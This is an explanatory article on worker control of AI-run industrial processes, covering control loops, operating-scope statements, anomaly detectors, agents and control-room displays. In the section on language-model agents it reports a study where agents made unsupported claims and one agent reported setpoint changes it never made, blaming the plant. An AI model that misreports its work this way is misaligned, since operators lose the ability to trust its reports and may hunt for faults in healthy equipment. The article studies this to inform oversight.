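# How workers keep control of industrial systems that use AI

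## What does it mean for a worker to control an automated production process?

In automated production, equipment measures its own output and corrects itself without waiting for a person. Oil refineries, paper mills and dairies have worked this way for decades. The people in their control rooms watch the process, change its targets and deal with whatever goes wrong. In an AI-enabled industrial system, the corrections are calculated at least partly by a learned model, which is software trained on data instead of given hand-written rules. The model may only recommend a control action, or it may carry the action out. There is usually still an operator, the worker who runs or supervises the equipment during production. People usually assume that the operator is in control, but it is not obvious what control can mean when the equipment makes nearly all the adjustments.

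### Sensors, controllers and safety systems

The basic unit of plant control is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, which can be hardware or software. The controller compares the value with its setpoint, the target that somebody has given it, and computes how to adjust the process to reach that target. An actuator, such as a valve, a switch or a motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again.

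An invented plant makes this concrete (all its numbers are invented too). A continuous dryer takes in damp granules at one end, blows hot air through them and lets them out at the other end about twenty minutes later. The air should be at 160 °C. If the sensor reads 150 °C, the controller opens the gas valve on the burner further. In the simplest kind of controller the correction is proportional to the gap:

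extra valve opening = K × (setpoint − measured temperature)

If K is 2 percentage points per degree, a 10 °C gap opens the valve by 20 points and a 2 °C gap opens it by 4. A rule this simple tends to leave the temperature slightly off target, so plants commonly use PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, which also accounts for how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. None of this involves learning. An engineer picks K and can explain afterwards why the valve moved.

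Operators follow the process from a control room, on screens that engineers call the human-machine interface. The screens show current and past values, and operators or engineers use them to change setpoints and controller settings. NIST separates three configurations. In an open loop, fixed settings determine the output. In a closed loop, like the dryer's, the controller uses the measured output to make corrections. In manual mode, people control the system completely. The mode is the current division of control between the system and the operator. NIST advises plants to design for stepping down through modes when something fails, from full automation, to operation with more human involvement, to operation with no automation.

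The safety system is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when it passes a fixed limit. In the hypothetical dryer, it has its own temperature sensor and shut-off valve, and it cuts the burner at 200 °C regardless of what the controller is computing. This guards against fire, but granules that stay in the hot air too long scorch well below 200 °C, so the dryer can ruin a whole shift's output without reaching the limit. The controller and the operator therefore have to maintain product quality and detect drift early.

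Two of the design considerations that NIST lists are in tension. Human oversight and control of a dangerous process are essential in most safety-critical operations, but some processes need a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably deliver, so automated controllers may be necessary. NIST puts the cycle times of control loops anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. Both points are right, so controlling a process has to mean having a say over its targets and mode, and being able to step in. If it meant making each adjustment, nobody would control even the plain dryer with its one-line formula, because its gas valve moves far more often than a person could move it.

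### Where a learned model enters

A learned model can enter this arrangement at four points, and the operator's position is different at each.

In the mildest arrangement, the software recommends and the operator acts. *Humans and cyber-physical systems as teammates?*, a 2023 paper by researchers in Chemnitz and Munich, gives the example of decision support for thermal spraying, which coats a part with heated material. The operator really controls the process only if she can check the recommendations she follows. The paper warns that a model that draws only on sensor data may represent the process in terms that mean nothing to her, which would leave her and the software with no common basis for a decision.

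In a more automated arrangement, the model supplies setpoints to ordinary controllers. Large plants already use distributed control systems. As NIST describes them, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to field controllers, which operate the valves and motors. Engineers can put a learned model in the supervisory position without changing the rest of the system.

In the invented dryer, a learned controller receives moisture readings for the arriving granules and the finished product, and every five minutes it sets a new air temperature and a new feed rate in tonnes per hour. Ordinary controllers hold the burner and the feed screw to those values, as before. The 200 °C cut-off that protects against fire is also unchanged and has no connection to the model. One operator supervises the dryer from the control room, along with several other units. The learned controller now sets the targets,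 which used to be the operator's main job.

Under direct control, the AI model adjusts the valves itself, without an ordinary controller in between. The best-documented case is a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points, at a chemical plant of the Japanese rubber maker ENEOS Materials. Weather kept disturbing the level of liquid in the column, and the plant's existing control software had difficulty with two key valves, so operators set them by hand, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, replaced the manual work with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward. The algorithm ran the column for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed for most of a year, and ENEOS Materials then adopted the algorithm for regular use,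 as Yokogawa (2023) announced. The two companies report that the liquid level stayed stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. They also report that operators no longer had to make manual inputs, which reduced their workload and stress.

These are the supplier's and the customer's own figures, and the announcement does not include how often an operator took back control of the valves. In the announcement, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, calls the design of the reward function, the formula that scores the algorithm's behaviour during training, the key to reinforcement learning. In an ordinary control loop, the operator can see the goal on the screen as a setpoint and change it, but here part of the goal is in a formula that someone wrote before the algorithm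 first ran the column.

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) reported that several AI control agents were working at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents directly control the removal of acid gas, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. Payne (2025), in *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco*, describes how Yokogawa trained and checked the agents on a simulator of the plant before connecting them to the ordinary production control system. The company defines this kind of AI as able to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before, and an operator would want to know how far that ability goes.

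Robots and inspection stations can also act alone, each finishing a whole task such as picking a part or rejecting a faulty one, with a worker nearby to handle exceptions. *Humans and cyber-physical systems as teammates?* describes a robot for wiring control cabinets, whose development researchers followed for three years. The designers aimed for full automation and began by copying how people do the job. But the task proved too complex, and the designers had no idea what productive role workers could play. Workers ended up waiting and repeatedly stepping in when the robot made mistakes, and the researchers also saw skills degrade. After several attempts at correction, the project fell back on a plan to use the robot as a powerful tool for employees, with savings to come from their higher productivity.

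### What the criteria and the standards ask for

The wiring workers intervened constantly, but it would be odd to say that they were in control. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert platform on AI, provides terms for describing the difference between intervening and being in control. Its working group on the future of work published *Criteria for Human-Machine Interaction with AI* (2020) as guidance for workplaces. In *What is critical for human-centered AI at work?*, Mazarakis, Bernhard-Skala and colleagues (2023) group the criteria under four headings: the safety of the individual, the trustworthiness of the AI's operation, an appropriate division of functions between people and machines, and good working conditions. They add that companies do not apply such principles consistently, because productivity and cost-cutting compete with them.

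One of the platform's two criteria that bear most directly on control is "agency and situation control". Agency concerns who acts, while situation control concerns who starts actions and coordinates their sequence at a given moment. Workers can have much of one and little of the other. In the cabinet-wiring project, the workers acted often, but they had to act whenever the robot failed. An operator who dozes through a quiet night but could take over the dryer whenever she chose has more situation control than they had.

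The other is "adaptivity, error tolerance, and customizability". Adaptivity means that a system can change its behaviour in response to its surroundings or its users, and customizability means that people can fit the system to their own way of working. The working group names error tolerance but does not define it. This is a gap because the three properties are distinct. The invented dryer could adapt well to every load of granules and still accept a typing error that changes 160 °C to 190 °C.

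The usability standard ISO 9241-110, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), offers more precise wording. It sets out seven principles for designing interactive systems. Under the controllability principle, a system lets the user "maintain control of the user interface and the interactions", including their speed, sequence and fit to the individual. The recommendations for this principle cover interruption by the user, flexibility and individualization. Under the self-descriptiveness principle, a system makes its "capabilities and use immediately obvious" by presenting information where the user needs it. The recommendations for this principle concern whether the information is present and easy to see, and whether the system clearly shows its processing status.

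Both definitions are useful, but neither is about a factory. ISO's controllability is control of the interface. An operator might be able to pause, reorder and rearrange everything on her screens and still have no influence on the air temperature. ISO's own example is a person who uses the undo function to try out different styles for a presentation, but an operator can't undo the scorching of granules. The standard applies to interactive systems in general, and its scope note excludes the specifics of safety-critical systems and AI features, which is where an AI-run dryer belongs. The two principles therefore need to be extended from the screen to the process behind it.

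*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides most of that extension. It covers human oversight of AI in general, from radiology to critical infrastructure. It argues that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the causal influence to carry it out. The organisational factors it lists for effective oversight include available time and resources, and clear responsibilities. The framework came from a research seminar rather than an experiment, so it shows what experts from several disciplines could agree on, but not how much each factor matters.

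### Five conditions for control

Together, these sources support the working definition that a worker controls an automated process when she knows its operating scope, sees its current state, and has the means, time and permission to change what it does. The operating scope is the tasks, conditions and ranges for which the system's makers designed and tested it. Scope and state come from the demand for understanding and from self-descriptiveness, which covers capabilities as well as status. The means to change the process is causal influence, and ISO's interruption by the user is one form of it. Time and permission come from the organisational side, which a screen designer would not think to consider.

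We can test whether all five conditions are necessary by supposing that, in the invented dryer, one condition fails while the other four hold.

Suppose engineers trained and tested the dryer's learned controller on granules with 20 to 35% moisture. After a wet week, a load arrives at 42%. The operator sees the reading on her screen, and she has a working switch to manual mode, half an hour to act and her manager's standing permission to use the switch. She lacks only knowledge of the range the controller was trained and tested on, which nobody has told her. She reasonably leaves the dryer in automatic, since that has always worked, and the granules come out damp.

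Suppose a worker knows the tested range by heart, but a crust forms on the moisture sensor at the outlet. The sensor keeps showing the target of 8% while the product dries out to 3%. Every reading she sees is normal. She would step in at once if she could see how dry the product was, and she has everything else she needs to do so.

An operator can have accurate information on the screen and still be unable to control the process. For example, she sees that the product is over-drying and enters an air temperature of 150 °C. Within five minutes, the learned controller replaces it with its next setpoint, 172 °C. The software gives her no way to hold her setpoint or switch to manual control. She can press the emergency stop, which halts the dryer with a full load of hot granules inside, but she cannot make the modest correction that the situation calls for. This is a failure of means, and it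 is easy to miss because the screen accepted her number. Stops, overrides and handovers have very different effects on a running process, so the presence of a button is weak evidence that a worker has control.

An operator can lose control of a process solely because she lacks time. Suppose the feed screw on a dryer jams. The granules already inside take all the heat meant for a full load and scorch within two minutes. The air is at 170 °C, and the safety system correctly does nothing. The alarm is clear, the operator knows what a jam means, and she has a working manual switch that she is allowed to use. But she is halfway through restarting a pump on another unit, cannot safely stop, and needs three minutes to get to the dryer. She would have saved the load if the dryer had been the only unit in her care. Whether an operator has control of the same equipment can therefore depend on the staffing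 plan.

Finally, suppose management rules that only the process engineer may take the dryer out of automatic, because operators did so often last month and output fell. The operator sees the product going wrong, knows why, and has the switch and twenty minutes to act. She phones the engineer, who tells her to leave it. She is still physically able to press the switch, but that is not enough to give her control of the dryer, because she would be risking her job and the plant cannot count on her to do that.

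In all five cases the staffing plan lists a human supervisor for the dryer. Gaube and colleagues warn about this kind of arrangement, in which badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

The cases also show that an operator's control of a machine depends on the situation. The operator who cannot respond to the jammed screw in time may have ample control over a slow drift in moisture on the same afternoon. A plant would therefore have to assess its operators' control of the dryer separately for each foreseeable upset.

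Skill is the obvious candidate for a sixth condition. An operator who has not run the dryer by hand for three years may have a working switch to manual mode but not know what to do after pressing it, and the loss of skill in the cabinet-wiring project suggests that this is a real risk. The working definition treats this as a failure of means, because a way to act includes the ability to use it, but listing skill separately would work just as well. Inattention, however, is a failure to use control rather than a lack of it. An operator can meet all five conditions and still be looking at the wrong screen when the moisture starts to fall. Only experiments can establish how often this happens.

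## How do workers learn which situations the system is built to handle?

A card showing the tested moisture range, 20 to 35%, would have been enough for the dryer operator who left the learned controller in automatic when the wet load arrived. But most of an operating scope does not fit on a card, such as the materials, the condition of the sensors, and combinations of readings that are each harmless on their own.

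### Writing the scope down

The most developed method for specifying the situations a system is built to handle comes from automated driving. Engineers define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a vehicle's automation should function, such as kinds of weather, geographic areas and times of day. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites two standards for defining it, PAS 1883 from the British Standards Institution and ISO 34503. Aviation has also adopted the idea, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026).

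An operational design domain has two parts, a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, such as a car's speed. The ontology records how the parameters constrain one another. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed. Christensen and colleagues observe that some ranges are quite obvious, but the connections between parameters can be almost impossible to define in advance.

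A factory needs both parts, and it also needs entries for the work itself. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske et al., 2025) similarly includes the farming process, such as planting or harvesting, because the surroundings alone do not describe everything a farm machine has to handle. In a factory, a dryer that runs well in steady production may run badly during start-up, and its raw material can change with every delivery.

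For the invented dryer, a scope statement might look like this (every entry is invented).

| Part of the statement | Entry for the dryer | How the operator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Steady production; a person runs start-up, shutdown and cleaning | Her own knowledge of the shift |
| Material | Uncoated granules from two named suppliers | Delivery note |
| Variable ranges | Feed moisture 20–35%, air temperature 140–180 °C, feed rate 2–5 tonnes per hour | Live readings |
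| Combinations | Air above 170 °C only when feed moisture is above 28% | Two live readings and the rule |
| Sensor health | Both moisture sensors matched a laboratory sample within the last day | Laboratory log |
| Permitted movement | Feed screw turns forward only | Live reading |
| Excluded conditions | First hour after burner maintenance; any restart with granules inside | Maintenance log, shift handover |

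For a robot, the movement entry would be much longer. It would give the space the arm may move through, the speed limits and whether people may be inside that space. EU machinery law uses the phrase "defined task and movement space" for this kind of boundary.

The right-hand column shows a limit of the comparison with driving. A driver can see fog through the windscreen, but the dryer's operator sits in a control room and cannot see the granules. She depends on instruments for the ranges and on paperwork or colleagues for most of the rest. If the delivery note stays in the warehouse office, she has no way of knowing that the material is out of scope.

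### What an operator needs besides the manual

The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines instructions for use as the information on intended use, proper use, precautions and safety that a manufacturer provides when a machine goes on the market or into service. A manual can therefore state that a dryer handles feed moisture up to 35%, but the manufacturer writes it before the dryer processes its first load.

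During a shift, the operator needs to know whether the current load is within the range the system is built to handle, how close it is to the limit, and what to do if it goes outside. Suppose the manual sets the limit for feed moisture at 35%, and moisture has risen from 31% to 34% in the past hour. At that rate it will reach the limit in twenty minutes, which is enough time to slow the feed or take over. To estimate this, she needs the recent trend as well as the limit in the manual.

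An operator needs warning that the system is nearing its limits because taking over is itself a task. Gaube and colleagues use the term handover for a person taking control when an AI system fails or reaches the boundary of its competence. They describe three ways oversight can reduce harm and rank handover as the least demanding. The other two are detecting the system's errors and having the person and the system together outperform either one alone. A safe handover still requires the person to be sufficiently aware of the situation. An operator who learns of the boundary only when the product is already spoiled has had no chance to prepare.

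A worker standing next to a picking robot can see for herself that a part is oily or bent, so she may need only a short list on the cell door of the parts the robot cannot handle. In the control room, operators rely on software to detect many of the situations the system is not built to handle, and how to present the warnings is a separate design problem.

### Checks that software can run during production

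The simplest check compares each reading with a minimum and a maximum. In the dryer, a moisture reading of 42% triggers an alarm because it is above the 35% maximum. The reason for the alarm is easy to understand, but the check treats each variable separately, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

For example, suppose that in the dryer's training data air temperature averaged 160 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and feed moisture averaged 27.5% with a standard deviation of 3 points. (The standard deviation measures the usual spread around an average.) Wetter granules got hotter air, so the two variables mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.9. Today a dry load has followed a wet one while the air is still hot. The temperature is 172 °C, 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the moisture is 23%, 1.5 standard deviations below average. Each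 value is well within its usual range.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average of the data while taking the correlation into account. For two variables, with x and y as the deviations in standard deviations and ρ as the correlation, its square is:

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

With x = 1.5, y = −1.5 and ρ = 0.9, this gives:

D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45

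If the training data follow a bell-shaped distribution in both variables, 99% of normal points have a squared distance below 9.21, and today's point is far above that. An ordinary wet load, with temperature and moisture both 1.5 standard deviations high, would have a squared distance of only (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19, or about 2.4.

The difference is easier to see in the gap between the two deviations, x − y. Temperature and moisture normally move together, so the gap stays close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Today it is 3, almost seven times that. Hot air is meeting dry feed, and the training data contain hardly any examples of how fast granules scorch in that state. The controller may still choose a good setpoint, but a large distance means that nobody has grounds to rely on that choice, so the operator has reason to look closely or take over.

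The formula also assumes that normal operation forms a single oval cloud of points. If a plant dries one product at 150 °C and another at 175 °C, a temperature of 162 °C gets a small distance because it is close to the overall average, even though the dryer has never run at that temperature. Different operating regimes cause trouble for more elaborate detectors too. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one regime of a simulated chemical plant is not guaranteed to work in another.

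Christensen and colleagues deal with irregular shapes by measuring closeness to individual past operating points instead of to one average. Each stored point gets a local affinity, a score of 1 at the point itself that falls towards 0 with distance. The software then combines the scores:

affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

If three past points give a new condition scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and all others give 0, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. The condition is in scope if the affinity reaches a threshold, which engineers set using separate data and a documented limit on how many valid conditions they are willing to exclude. Engineers can also supply conditions they know are out of scope, and the procedure shrinks the reach of nearby points until those conditions fall outside. The method avoids neural-network detectors because they would need their own training, assurance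 and operational design domain.

Another approach is to check the model's predictions against measurements. Suppose the dryer's software predicts the moisture of the finished granules. Engineers set aside 99 normal loads that they did not use for training and record the size of the difference between the predicted and measured moisture for each. They sort the differences from smallest to largest and, for an error rate of 5%, take the 95th, since (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that difference is 0.6 percentage points, a prediction of 8.0% becomes an interval from 7.4% to 8.6%, and a measurement outside it raises an alarm. With this procedure, a form of conformal prediction, at most 5% of normal loads should cause a false alarm, whichever model the software uses.

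That promise holds only if new loads are so similar to the 99 earlier ones that shuffling the order of all of them would make no difference. A plant can't assume this, because dryers wear and seasons change. The interval in the example also has the same width for every load. When hot air meets dry feed, the software still gives a margin of error of 0.6 points, and the operator learns that the prediction was wrong when scorched granules come out about twenty minutes later.

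Recent work tries to fix both weaknesses. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, proposes control charts that display the uncertainty, so that a sudden spike can serve as an early warning. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), at IBM Research, use past predictions to keep adjusting the calibration as conditions change. Their method produces a score that staff can read directly as a false alarm rate. But if a fault develops slowly enough, the continual adjustment may lead the software to treat it as normal.

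None of these checks can detect a change in a variable that no sensor measures. Suppose a supplier starts coating its granules with a binder that scorches at 165 °C. Temperature, moisture and feed rate are all ordinary, the Mahalanobis distance is small, and the finished moisture is as predicted, but the binder scorches and ruins the product. A more sophisticated calculation on the same readings would not help. The plant would need a new sensor or a person who notices the change of material, and the material entry in the scope statement gives that person a reason to act. A crusted moisture sensor creates the same problem, because the plant then no longer measures moisture.

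### Error rates on industrial data

Researchers have mostly tested such detectors on simulators, especially the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 methods on data from two real pilot-scale distillation processes at the Technical University of Munich. Average scores were far below those researchers commonly report for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. The data came from *NoBOOM*, a 2025 collection that its creators present as the first of its kind from real chemical processes. It also includes data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

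The scores in that comparison combine misses and false alarms, so a plant cannot use them to work out how often an operator would have to respond. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) fixed the false alarm rate in advance. A detector that runs every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it interrupts the operator about 29 times a day, and at 0.1%, about three times. Blakely compared 11 detectors at the 0.1% rate, using the Tennessee Eastman simulator and recordings from a real sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels, with artificial disturbances added to both.

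The results on the simulator were a poor guide to the real plant. When a sensor drifted slowly, the better of two neural-network detectors flagged every disturbed reading on the simulator but only 10% on the plant. Older statistical methods did much better. On the plant, the best of them flagged every disturbed reading for seven of nine disturbances, but it missed 94% of the readings when a flow oscillated. When old readings replaced live ones, every detector missed all of them on both the simulator and the plant, as expected if the readings no longer carry information about the plant. These percentages are of individual readings, so a detector that misses 90% of them may still draw attention to a disturbance that lasts for hours.

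Blakely also tested plain range limits. They caused no false alarms, but across eight disturbances their median detection rate was zero at the three milder severity levels and 11% at the most extreme. So the absence of a limit alarm is very weak evidence that a process is in scope.

One detector scored readings by how quickly they changed. It ranked a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because healthy sensors always show some noise. Methods that compared levels easily detected the frozen sensor, since it had stuck far from its normal value. The crusted sensor in the invented dryer would be harder to detect because it is stuck at 8%, the expected reading. Only the laboratory sample in the scope statement would probably reveal the fault.

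The sodium loop ran at steady state for nearly the whole recording, with no start-ups or shutdowns. Blakely expects learned detectors to overtake the statistical ones in plants that change operating conditions often, but the study could not test this. A plant that makes a new product every week should not choose a detector based on this ranking.

Stated error rates need the same caution. Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, used more than five million ten-minute records from 36 turbines in three wind farms. Their main detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds how readings normally vary together and scores a new reading by how badly it fits that pattern. They set its alarm limit with the conformal procedure at a nominal error rate of 0.5%, then tested it on 19 normal cases and 18 anomalies from 13 turbines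 that had played no part in choosing the method. In the normal cases, it flagged 13.5% of readings on average, 27 times the nominal rate. The preprint warns that the assumption behind the guarantee fails because turbine readings depend on earlier readings and conditions change.

Liu and colleagues counted a whole event only when there were as many alerts as twelve unbroken hours of alerts would produce. Their comparison includes isolation forests, which score a reading by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest.

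| Detector | False alarms (19 normal cases) | Missed (18 anomalies) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, limit set on separate data | 4 | 13 |
| PCA, limit set on its own training data | 12 | 5 |
| Isolation forest, tuned on other turbines | 9 | 6 |
| Isolation forest, fixed settings | 17 | 5 |

None of the detectors in the table would be good enough for a plant that wanted to leave monitoring to software. The detector with the fewest false alarms missed 72% of the anomalies, and the isolation forest with fixed settings raised a false alarm in almost every normal case. The main detector missed all five anomalies at one of the three wind farms, but counting only false alarms would make it look excellent there, because it classified 99.9% of normal readings correctly.

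### Language-model agents

The checks so far need a fixed list of inputs and some training data to compare them with. Neither is available for a language-model agent, which uses a general text model to plan steps and operate other software. The plant usually can't access the model's training data, and the instruction can be any sentence somebody types. For example, a night-shift operator might tell an agent on the invented dryer to save gas until morning. The agent could lower the air temperature, slow the feed or do both, and no engineer has listed when each would be sensible.

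*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) describes this difference formally. In ordinary software, engineers fix the specification during design. An agent's specification forms only at run time, from an event and the current context, within boundaries that the context sets. Engineers can inspect those boundaries in advance, but not each plan the agent will form.

Agents of this kind are still a small part of factory research. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) reviewed 88 papers on industrial agents and placed 19 of them in production and manufacturing control. Researchers who propose agents for process plants often want them to handle situations that conventional automation does not cover. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) starts from faults that operators now have to resolve themselves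 because the plant's predefined logic does not cover them. Restricting such an agent to a complete list of permitted conditions would defeat its purpose.

One approach is to restrict what the system can do. The model proposes a recovery step, and a separate validator checks it against formal rules or in a simulation before it is carried out. This makes it easier to state which situations the system can handle, but the answer then depends partly on the validator, which is only as good as its rules or its simulation of the plant. The model also needs knowledge of the plant, which *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes is scattered across many kinds of engineering documents.

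Testing can add some information about the conditions a system can handle. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) tested a model on the Tennessee Eastman process, giving it the information an operator would have, a limited set of actions, a validator and a simulator for trying out actions first. In a matched comparison on the most demanding scenario, changing only the model's reasoning effort, which sets how much it computes before answering, changed the outcome. A scope statement for an agent would therefore have to name the model and its settings as well as the faults engineers had tested. That is difficult if an outside supplier runs the model. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) doubts that closed models suit chemical plants at all, because such plants must be able to audit their systems.

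*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports on 14 runs in which agents controlled a live plant whose setpoints included chilled water, supply air, a fan and a drying rotor. Every change had to pass through a safety layer that limited which setpoints the agent could alter, how large each step could be and how far a setpoint could move in total. Across the runs, 61 commands reached the layer, which blocked 25. Fifteen were for a setpoint that was off limits in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one exceeded the limit on step size. The agents still brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 runs, and no person changed a setpoint during any of them.

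This is good evidence that a plant can state and enforce a scope of action, but it also shows that the scope can conflict with an agent's other instructions. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint. The agents were following the plant's own knowledge base, which advises adjusting that setpoint together with the supply air, but the permissions for the run did not allow it.

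However, limits on an agent's actions cannot guarantee that its instructions make sense. If the dryer's agent may lower the air temperature by at most 10 °C, it can obey the order to save gas, stay within every limit and still send out damp granules all night. A plant can therefore list what an agent may change and which situations engineers have tried, but it cannot reliably specify every situation the agent can handle.

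Operators also can't safely rely on the agent to tell them which situations it can handle. In *Narrow and Deep*, 24 to 68% of one model's factual claims, depending on the run, had no support in the evidence available to it at the time. For another model, which read the plant's data at every turn, the share was 4 to 19%. In one run, an agent reported five setpoint changes over more than three hours in which it had issued no command. It twice noted that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. An operator who relied on those reports would have looked for a fault in healthy equipment.

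## How do workers know what the system is doing and when they can intervene?

An AI agent's account of its own work can be false, so operators have to follow the process by other means, mostly through measurements displayed on screens. Psychologists call an operator's mental picture of the process "situation awareness". *A Concept for Autonomous Problem-Solving in Intralogistics Scenarios* (2025) cites Endsley's definition, which has three parts: perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting how it will develop.

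In the invented dryer, suppose the moisture of the finished granules falls from 8.0% to 7.2%. The operator perceives this if she notices the reading. She understands it if she connects it with the drier load that arrived half an hour ago, and she projects it if she expects the moisture to reach 6% in a quarter of an hour unless the air gets cooler. She also has to know what the learned controller is doing about it. She could read every number correctly but not know that the controller has already lowered the air temperature. If she then takes over and lowers it again, the granules will come out damp twenty minutes later.

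### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person misjudges who or what is in control. Suppose the dryer's software lets an operator control the feed rate manually while the air temperature stays in automatic. A day-shift operator sets it up this way and goes home. The only word at the top of the screen is MANUAL, even though the air temperature is still in automatic.

The night operator reads it and concludes that nothing on the dryer will change unless she changes it. She turns to another unit while the learned controller goes on adjusting the air temperature every five minutes. A colleague could make the opposite mistake. He sees the temperature change by itself, concludes that the whole dryer is in automatic, and waits for the controller to slow the feed. The controller won't do so, because the feed rate is in manual, and nobody is adjusting it. Both operators are mistaken about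 which settings the controller is adjusting. They already understand the condition of the granules, so more process readings would not help them.

Handovers of control need particular care. In research on autonomous ships, which people can supervise from the shore, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) found that unsafe human control actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Like a ship's supervisor on shore, an operator running a dryer from a control room knows the equipment mainly through instruments, although a dryer is much simpler to run than a ship.

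### What a display has to answer

At any moment, the operator should be able to answer five questions from her screen without phoning anyone. The entries below are invented.

| Question | What the dryer's screen could show at 14:20 |
|---|---|
| Who controls what? | Air temperature: learned controller. Feed rate: operator, since 14:10 |
| What will the system do next, and why? | Raise the air from 164 to 168 °C at 14:25, because feed moisture rose from 26% to 29% |
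| How near is it to its scope limit? | Feed moisture 29%, limit 35%; about 50 minutes away at the present trend |
| Which interventions are open? | Hold the present temperature, switch it to manual, or stop the feed |
| How long do they stay open? | Holding prevents the next change until 14:25; manual control remains available |

Software can calculate the distance to the scope limit with range checks or the other methods for comparing new conditions with tested ones. The last row takes a different calculation, because an intervention can remain available long after it has stopped being useful:

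time left to act = time until damage − time the action takes to work

Suppose a fault in the gas valve makes the dryer's air heat up by 1 °C a minute. The air is now at 172 °C, and this load of granules scorches at 186 °C, so damage is fourteen minutes away. The operator can close a second gas valve, but the air would keep warming at the same rate for another four minutes, so she has ten minutes to act. If she needs three minutes to finish another task and work out the cause, she has seven to spare. A countdown showing fourteen minutes would be correct about when the granules scorch, but it would mislead her about how long she has to act.

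Mode indicators show whether the worker or the system controls each variable. On the dryer, each variable that can switch between the two needs its own indicator next to its value. The indicator should also use feedback from the equipment. If it changes to "manual" merely because somebody pressed the manual button, it will be wrong whenever the change to manual control fails.

A trend display plots a dryer's recent readings, and a forecast display adds the controller's planned setpoints and predicted moisture, so the operator can see a problem before it reaches the outlet. However, a forecast made by the same model that runs the dryer will repeat that model's errors. If a crust on the moisture sensor keeps the reading at 8%, the forecast may also stay flat at 8% and falsely reassure the operator.

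A worker standing beside a robot needs signals she can notice without turning to a screen. Designers can put lamps on the robot or its cell, with colours for its modes, and use a projector to mark on the floor or workbench where the arm is about to move. When the robot is standing still, a lamp for automatic mode looks the same whether the robot has finished or is waiting for a part and will move as soon as the part arrives. A projected path can show the next movement before it starts. But a pallet can block the projection, so the absence of a marked path should never serve as a signal that it is safe to reach in.

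A handover request is a message asking an operator to take control. "Attention required" is a poor request because the operator has to work out what to do before she can act. A better one for the dryer would be: "Take over air temperature by 14:32. Feed moisture is above the tested range. Without a response, the fallback controller will start." A fallback controller is a simpler, tested controller that replaces the learned one. The software should keep control until she accepts or the deadline passes, and then show on the screen who has control. Otherwise, she may think the software is still in control when it has already stopped.

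The system should also notify operators when it returns to automatic control. One operator entered 150 °C, and the learned controller replaced it with 172 °C. A notice would have shown her that her setting no longer applied, but she would still have had no way to keep it.

### Experiments on transparency

Researchers call a display transparent when it lets people see what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, found by screening 1,575 papers, that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Eight of the experiments used a model that divides the information into levels. In one of these eight, a machine accompanied a squad of soldiers. Its display showed its current resources, its priorities, and the consequences for its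 future resources, which correspond fairly closely to Endsley's perceiving, understanding and projecting.

When people responded to the automation's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload. This finding does not cover people who only monitored the automation, as a dryer operator may do for most of a quiet night. The results also varied between tasks and displays. An earlier review of five experiments found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance, and in one of those experiments the size of people's pupils suggested extra mental effort.

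Nine of the 17 experiments in the review were military, and only one concerned nuclear power and one robotics. The review therefore offers very little support for claims about lamps or projected paths on factory robots. A plant that installs these signals should test whether its own workers can use them to predict the robot's next movement.

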